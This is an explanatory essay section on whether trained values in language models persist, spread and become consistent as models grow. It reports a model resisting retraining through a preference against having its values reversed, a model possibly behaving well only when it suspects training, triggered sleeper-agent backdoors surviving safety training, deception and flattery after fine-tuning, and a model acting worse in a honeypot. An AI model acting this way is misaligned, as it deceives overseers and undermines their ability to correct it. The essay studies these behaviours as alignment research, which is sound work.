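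Existing evidence is mixed. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a honeypot when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, so its good conduct was partly tied to the Claude character. But Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which a user's message says that a coin toss will decide between a maths problem and a request to help poison a city's water. The message stops before the result, and the model has to continue it in the user's voice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the coin land on the maths problem 88% of the time and on the poison 1% of the time. Before its later training, the same model typically favoured neither outcome in tests like this. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected what the model wrote as the user. Marks and colleagues don't think such observations settle much, and a single coin toss is certainly less informative than the shipping test would be.

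Which account is right may also change. Programs that learned chess and Go entirely by playing became very good at pursuing a goal without any human characters to imitate. Marks and colleagues expect that much larger amounts of reinforcement learning will give language models more opportunity to develop goals that belong to no character, though they had seen no clear sign of this during 2025, when such training grew a great deal. If it does happen, developers will lose one of the persona account's main reassurances, that a dangerous AI would have recognizably human faults they would know to look for, such as ambition or resentment.

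## How trained dispositions change with model size

Most of these experiments changed a model's dispositions and left its abilities roughly unchanged, but Soares's prediction is about what happens when abilities grow. Researchers can get some evidence about growth by giving models of different sizes the same training and comparing the results. A model's size is its number of parameters, so an 8B model has eight billion.

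The question of whether trained dispositions get "stronger" with model size conflates four measurements. For example, trainers might reward a small model and a large one for admitting their mistakes in conversations about cooking.

| Measurement | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of learning: examples it needs before it admits 90% of its mistakes | 2,000 | 200 |
| Persistence: mistakes it still admits after later training in sales | 60% | 30% |
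| Spread: mistakes it admits in medical conversations | 10% | 50% |
| Consistency: how often it reacts the same way to the same mistake twice | 82% | 98% |

The large model learns honesty faster and applies it more widely and more consistently, but it loses more of it in later training. Measuring only one of these properties could make size look either helpful or harmful, depending on which one was chosen.

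Persistence needs a more exact definition, because models start from different places. The *retention* of a disposition is

(rate after later training - baseline) ÷ (rate before later training - baseline)

where the baseline is the rate in a model that never had the original training. If the baseline is 0, a fall from 90% to 60% gives a retention of 60 ÷ 90, or 0.67. If untrained models already admit 40% of their mistakes, the same fall gives 20 ÷ 50, or 0.40. A retention of 1 means that the whole effect survived, and 0 means that none did.

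The formula also applies to bad dispositions, such as a habit of hiding mistakes, so high retention is desirable only if the disposition is. Testing whether values last as well as skills requires measuring both. If the large model cooks as well as ever after its sales training but its retention of honesty is 0.33, it has kept the skill better than the value.

### Learning a disposition

Very small models may be unable to learn some dispositions at all. *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* (2026) describes an attempt to train better habits into a 0.6B model. The model at first appeared to gain 33.9 points on the main measure of behaviour and 15.3 points on a programming test, but a fairer test reversed both results.

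*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment that compares models of several sizes. It uses an invented world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. Some models trained on documents about clerks who follow a charter of fairness, and others on documents about clerks who always hire the cheapest crew. This stage is called *midtraining* because it comes between pretraining on general text and the final fine-tuning. All the models then learned the job from 8,192 examples in which the crew the charter favoured was also the cheapest.

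As with the shiny diamond, both motives fit every example. The researchers then tested GLM-4.5-Air, a 110B model, on cases where the motives conflicted. The version midtrained on text about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the version midtrained on text about cheap crews chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. Midtraining also affected the 12B and 27B versions of Google's Gemma 3, but it had no effect on the 4B version at any of the three amounts of text the researchers tried, which went up to 50 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

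Within the Gemma family, the ability to learn a motive from documents about it seems to appear somewhere between 4B and 12B parameters. This mildly supports the idea that skills and values form together, because a model that understands documents better is also easier to give a motive to. However, the models adopted penny-pinching as readily as fairness.

Other evidence suggests that good behaviour is harder to train into a model than to undo, whatever the model's size. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) saved copies of a model at three points during fine-tuning. They then trained earlier copies on answers from later ones, and later copies on answers from earlier ones. The later copies always fitted their new answers with less error than the earlier copies did. But this difference didn't grow reliably with size. It was larger in the 13B version of Llama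 2 than in the 7B version in only four of nine comparisons.

### Losing it again

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study from Anthropic, trained models to misbehave when they saw a particular cue, then gave them ordinary safety training. The hidden misbehaviour survived and was most persistent in the largest models. This made many people worry that bad dispositions would become harder to remove as models grew.

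Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, such as safe answers to questions, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of bad behaviour. Models with more good training behaved better at first but deteriorated faster once the bad examples began. Among Qwen models with 0.5B, 4B and 7B parameters, the larger ones deteriorated faster at first and more slowly afterwards.

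They call this tendency *elasticity*, and explain it as a return towards the behaviour learned in pretraining. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, so they treat training as an attempt to compress several collections of text at once. When new data disturb the model, it gives up most of its fit to the small collections, because a good fit to the large ones saves more space. In their theory, this relationship holds for each collection:

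size of the collection × change in the model's fit to it = the same constant

When a model is disturbed, its good behaviour and what it learned in pretraining respond like two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches further. If the pretraining text is 10,000 times as large as the set of examples that taught the good behaviour, a small disturbance should damage that behaviour 10,000 times as much as it damages what the model learned in pretraining.

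The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Ordinary safety training mostly leaves out the secret cue, so it rarely rewards or penalizes the model's response to it. Ji and colleagues, by contrast, trained directly against the behaviour they had just taught. A disposition can persist through later training that never touches it and still be very fragile under training that opposes it.

The Qwen result also may not reflect a difference in persistence, because larger models generally learn more from a given number of examples. If a 7B model learns bad behaviour faster than a 0.5B model, it will seem to forget good behaviour faster, even if its good behaviour was no more fragile. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to train models of each size on the same bad examples, without any earlier good training, and measure how fast they changed.

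*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that the return to pretraining behaviour comes disproportionately from later training examples that clash most with what the aligned model would have said. This would follow from the update rule, since unlikely answers produce larger updates.

In the trading-clerk experiment, Baines and colleagues replaced only 164 of the 8,192 ambiguous examples (2%) with examples that favoured the opposite motive. In the 110B model, the rate of following the charter fell from 90% to 13%. If we treat the model trained only on ambiguous examples as the "before" case, retention is at most 13 ÷ 90, or 0.14, and any baseline above zero would lower it. The preference for cheap crews fell from 92% to 46%, so its retention is at most 0.50. Perhaps the profit motive weakened less because it is already common in ordinary text, as the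 elasticity theory would suggest.

Larger size gave little protection against conflicting examples, since 12B and 27B models were sensitive to them too. A large amount of midtraining gave little protection either. The model was midtrained on 190 million tokens and was still sensitive to fewer than 100,000 tokens of conflicting examples.

After losing its preference for the charter, the model retained its knowledge of the charter's rules and endorsed them in conversation about as often as before. In a related experiment with reinforcement learning, a 26B model often discussed the charter in its written reasoning, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the cheaper crew anyway. This illustrates Soares's distinction between knowing the right answer and acting on it, and asking this model about its values would not have revealed the problem.

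Later training can erase a disposition even when it doesn't target that disposition. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, gave further, harmless fine-tuning to models whose behaviour Li and colleagues' methods had improved. The good behaviour could disappear while the models' abilities stayed intact. It survived better if the models had first gone through midtraining, or if their alignment training had included ordinary answers that the model itself had written. Adding those answers only at the end restored lost ability but weakened the good behaviour.

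These are clear cases of a skill outlasting a value. They don't require the model to become more capable, or to reflect on anything.

The subject of the later training also matters. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), an 8B Llama model kept its compassion for animals through training in programming, but training in helpfulness weakened it. Perhaps a model that learns to give users whatever they ask for also learns not to raise objections on behalf of animals. The researchers haven't yet tested models of other sizes.

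### Values from pretraining

If models return to what they learned in pretraining, developers might do better to instill good values at that stage. Tice and colleagues greatly reduced misalignment by adding documents about well-behaved AIs to the pretraining data. To test whether the improvement lasted, they gave all their models the same later training, first on about two million conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers.

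Before this training, an ordinary model chose the misaligned action 44.7% of the time, and the model with good documents throughout pretraining chose it 9.2% of the time. Afterwards, when the prompt told them they were AI assistants, the rates were 41.0% and 12.4%. The gap between the two models shrank from 35.5 points to 28.6, so retention was 0.81. Measuring the later rate against the original 44.7% baseline instead gives 0.91, but this is less fair because the ordinary model improved too.

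The researchers also made models with documents about badly behaved AIs, and varied when the models read them. Applying the same calculation to the rates they report gives these retentions:

| When the model read the documents | Good AIs | Bad AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout pretraining | 0.81 | Effect reversed |
| Only in the last 9% or so of base training | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Only in the last 1% | 0.61 | 0.23 |

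The good disposition lasted much better than the bad one, probably because the later training included safety examples, which reinforced the effect of the good documents and countered that of the bad ones. This result therefore does not show that good values are naturally more durable.

In the reversed case, reading about bad AIs throughout pretraining raised misalignment by only 6 points. Surprisingly, after the later training, this model behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen plenty of bad behaviour may represent it more clearly, making it easier for later training to suppress.

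These figures are rough, since the prompts before and after differed slightly and the tests offered only two possible actions. All the models were the same size, 6.9B parameters. Tice and colleagues cite the elasticity results as a reason to expect pretraining to matter more in larger models, but they don't test this. If it's true, putting the right values into pretraining would be more effective in larger models, and correcting the wrong ones afterwards would be harder.

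### How far a disposition spreads

Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models tended to be more susceptible to emergent misalignment. A broader comparison from November 2026 found no clear relationship with size. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* covers eight open-weight models and 13 training sets, and scores each model on eight kinds of bad behaviour outside the subject of its training. The score is the share of the available room for deterioration that the training used up:

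(rate after training - rate before) ÷ (1 - rate before)

A model that deceives people in 50% of test cases before training and 75% afterwards has a deception score of 0.5. The comparison includes two pairs of models from the same family.

| Model | Average over all eight behaviours | Deception | Flattery | Dangerous content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.223 | 0.172 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.173 | 0.088 |
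| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 | 0.105 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.116 | 0.083 |

Misalignment spread a little less in the larger Qwen model than in the smaller one, and about equally in the two Gemma models. But training made the 12B Gemma model noticeably more prone to flattery and hardly affected flattery in the 4B model, so models with similar averages can differ in which bad behaviours spread.

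The difference between the Qwen models' misbehaviour scores may come entirely from which answers were scored, rather than from the models' dispositions. The scores count only coherent answers, and the share of coherent answers fell by 26.5 percentage points in the 8B model and by 12.9 in the 32B model.

Across model families, size predicts even less. A 14B Ministral model had the highest average score, 0.565, while a 70B Llama model scored 0.306 and Qwen3.8 27B scored 0.001. The researchers suspect that their training method, which adds a small number of adjustable parameters to a model, may not reach the parts of Qwen3.8 that matter.

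The spread of good dispositions is just as hard to summarize. Baines and colleagues left two of the trading charter's seven rules out of the fine-tuning examples. Reading about the charter before fine-tuning raised compliance with those two rules from 26% to 37% in the 27B Gemma model, and from 19% to 53% in the 110B GLM model. The disposition seems to have spread further in the larger model, but the two models come from different companies, so size may not explain the difference.

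A second test gave the opposite result. The researchers invented a version of Python with eight unusual rules, taught the models all eight through documents, and then gave them worked examples of only four. As the models practised those four, they followed the other four less, at every model size tested. If the same happened with a charter of values, demonstrating some of its principles could make models follow the rest less.

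There is no good evidence yet that trained dispositions, good or bad, reliably generalize more broadly as models grow. This weakens both the hopeful argument that larger models will infer the general principle behind a few good examples and the alarming argument that small mistakes in training will corrupt larger models more thoroughly.

### Consistent preferences

The clearest trend is that larger models have more consistent preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A model that chose at random would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples of outcomes, because two of the eight possible patterns of choices are cycles. The largest models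 produced them in less than 1% of triples.

They also checked whether a single numerical ranking could predict each model's choices. In their method, an outcome's value to the model varies around an average μ, with a standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μx - μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the function that gives the area under a bell curve. If x is better by 1 on average and both standard deviations are 1, the model chooses x 76% of the time. If both standard deviations shrink to 0.25, it chooses x 99.8% of the time. The averages haven't changed, so a model can become much more consistent without coming to prefer anything different.

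These rankings predicted choices better in more capable models. More capable models also gave their top-ranked answer more often when asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest did so more than 60% of the time.

Consistent preferences can still be bad. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, which its developers surely didn't intend. More capable models were, reassuringly, more averse to gaining power by coercion, but they were also less favourable to futures in which their own strongest preferences had been reversed.

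The larger Qwen models lost their good behaviour faster, even though that last finding might suggest that larger models should be harder to retrain. The two results are compatible because a preference about being retrained doesn't affect the update rule unless the model can act on it, for example by behaving well whenever it suspects that it is in training. Mazeika and colleagues note that their results don't show models actively resisting changes to their values.

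Later studies support the basic trend but limit what follows from it. Earlier work had mostly asked models what they preferred. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) instead examined their choices between real tasks, and again found that preferences became stronger and more coherent with capability. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings to some of the choices made by seven newer models and predicted 94.4% of the rest, but found a gap between these preferences and the models' behavior. The rankings stay stable under changes such as translating the questions, but *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) argues that they shift with the setting in which developers deploy a model, as shard theorists would expect.

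Greater consistency could arise in two ways, with different implications for whether values keep up with skill. The model might have many values in a stable balance, with honesty, caution and concern for patients each keeping some influence. Or one goal might have come to dominate the rest, as shard theory predicts for agentic shards in Chan's summary. Either could produce a ranking with no cycles. An AI that cared only about its grader's approval could rank outcomes with perfect consistency, and so could one with good values.

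Models' preferences also became more alike as the models became more capable, even across companies. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping pretraining data are responsible. If they are right, the similarity partly reflects that data rather than what developers later tried to teach.

### Systematic and random errors

A model that consistently prefers good outcomes may still act erratically on long, difficult tasks. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured this erratic behavior by splitting models' errors into a systematic part and a random part.

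Suppose the hospital AI should order 10 boxes of insulin. One version always orders 14, so its error is entirely systematic. Another orders 6 or 14 with equal probability. Its average order is exactly right, so its error is entirely random. Both are always four boxes out, which gives each an average squared error of 16. In general,

error = bias² + variance

where the bias is how far the average order is from the right one, and the variance measures how much the orders scatter around their own average. The *error-incoherence* is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 for the first AI and 1 for the second.

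Error-incoherence is easy to misread because it is the proportion of total error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 16 and a variance of 4, while a large model has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 2. The large model's total error is 3, compared with 20 for the small model, but its error-incoherence is 0.67, compared with 0.20.

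Hägele and colleagues used a similar measure for multiple-choice questions, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. They compared Qwen3 models of up to 32B parameters. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, the remaining errors became more systematic as model size increased. On the hardest questions, the random share of errors stayed the same or grew, though this trend was noisy.

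The randomness of a model's errors depended more on how long it worked than on its size. In every model tested, errors became more random as the model reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was true even between attempts at the same question, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain the pattern.

In another experiment, the researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate a simple program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. They learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably, which is roughly the reverse of a sharp left turn. But every training example came from a program moving towards the right target, so the networks had no opportunity to learn a wrong goal that fitted the examples equally well. Soares is worried about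 the possibility of such goals.

The researchers acknowledge this limit and point out that a model's systematic error has two sources: the model may depart from its training objective, and the objective may depart from what its developers wanted. Greater capability should shrink the first source, but the second will remain if the grader is wrong, and they worry it could come to account for most of the error. The experiments couldn't measure this because the tasks had clear right answers.

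Averaging several answers to the same question reduces the random error in proportion to the number of answers, but it does not reduce the systematic error. Averaging is useful for a quiz, but an AI acting in the world often can't undo a step and try again. If the AI had the wrong goal, averaging would only make it pursue that goal more consistently.

This study and *Utility Engineering* measured different things, so their findings can both hold. Choosing between two outcomes takes one short answer, while fixing a large program may take hundreds of actions. A model could have stable preferences and still fail to act on them consistently over a long task. Hägele and colleagues expect this inconsistency to make future failures look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. That seems plausible for models near the limit of their ability. It is less reassuring about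 tasks that have become easy for them, since the larger models' errors on easy questions were becoming more systematic.

### What else changes with size

Larger models often differ from smaller ones in more than size. Ji and colleagues compared copies of one small model, TinyLlama, after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. Although the copies were all the same size, those with more pretraining lost their good behaviour faster at first and more slowly later, as the larger Qwen models did. So an apparent effect of size could be partly an effect of the amount of pretraining data.

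Later training can have a similar effect. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) measures robustness as how far researchers can disturb the parameters behind a trained behaviour before it breaks down. Average robustness ranged from 0.48 in a 1.7B SmolLM2 model to 0.84 in a 7B Qwen2.5 model, but these models come from different families and were trained differently, so size may not explain the gap. Within a single 7B model, OLMo 2, robustness increased over the later stages of training.

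Giving every model the same fine-tuning doesn't remove the problem either. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* uses the same learning rate and amount of training for all eight models, but a setting that barely changes one model may change another a great deal. The researchers also trained each model only once on each set of examples, so a different random start might have reversed a difference as small as the one between the two Qwen models.

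More capable models may also be better at recognizing tests. Given a question about whether an AI would accept having its values changed, a large model may identify it as part of AI safety research, and a small one may not. The larger model could then look better or worse than it is. It could also look more consistent, if it answers all such questions based on what it has learned about how an AI is supposed to answer.

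Few of these comparisons include models close in size to the largest in use. The fine-tuning experiments with the trading clerks stop at 110B, and Tice and colleagues describe their own 6.9B models as orders of magnitude smaller than the largest commercial ones. *Utility Engineering* includes leading models of its time, but it mostly orders models by their scores on a general knowledge exam, so it compares different companies' models more than different sizes of the same model.

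Even a perfect comparison of model sizes would not show what happens to the values of a single AI that keeps learning after developers stop supervising it. Pope objected that an ancient forager and a modern office worker are separate training runs, and the same is true of a 4B model and a 27B model. Comparing the two models helps developers predict the result of repeating a training method on a larger network, which is useful because they usually train each new model from scratch.
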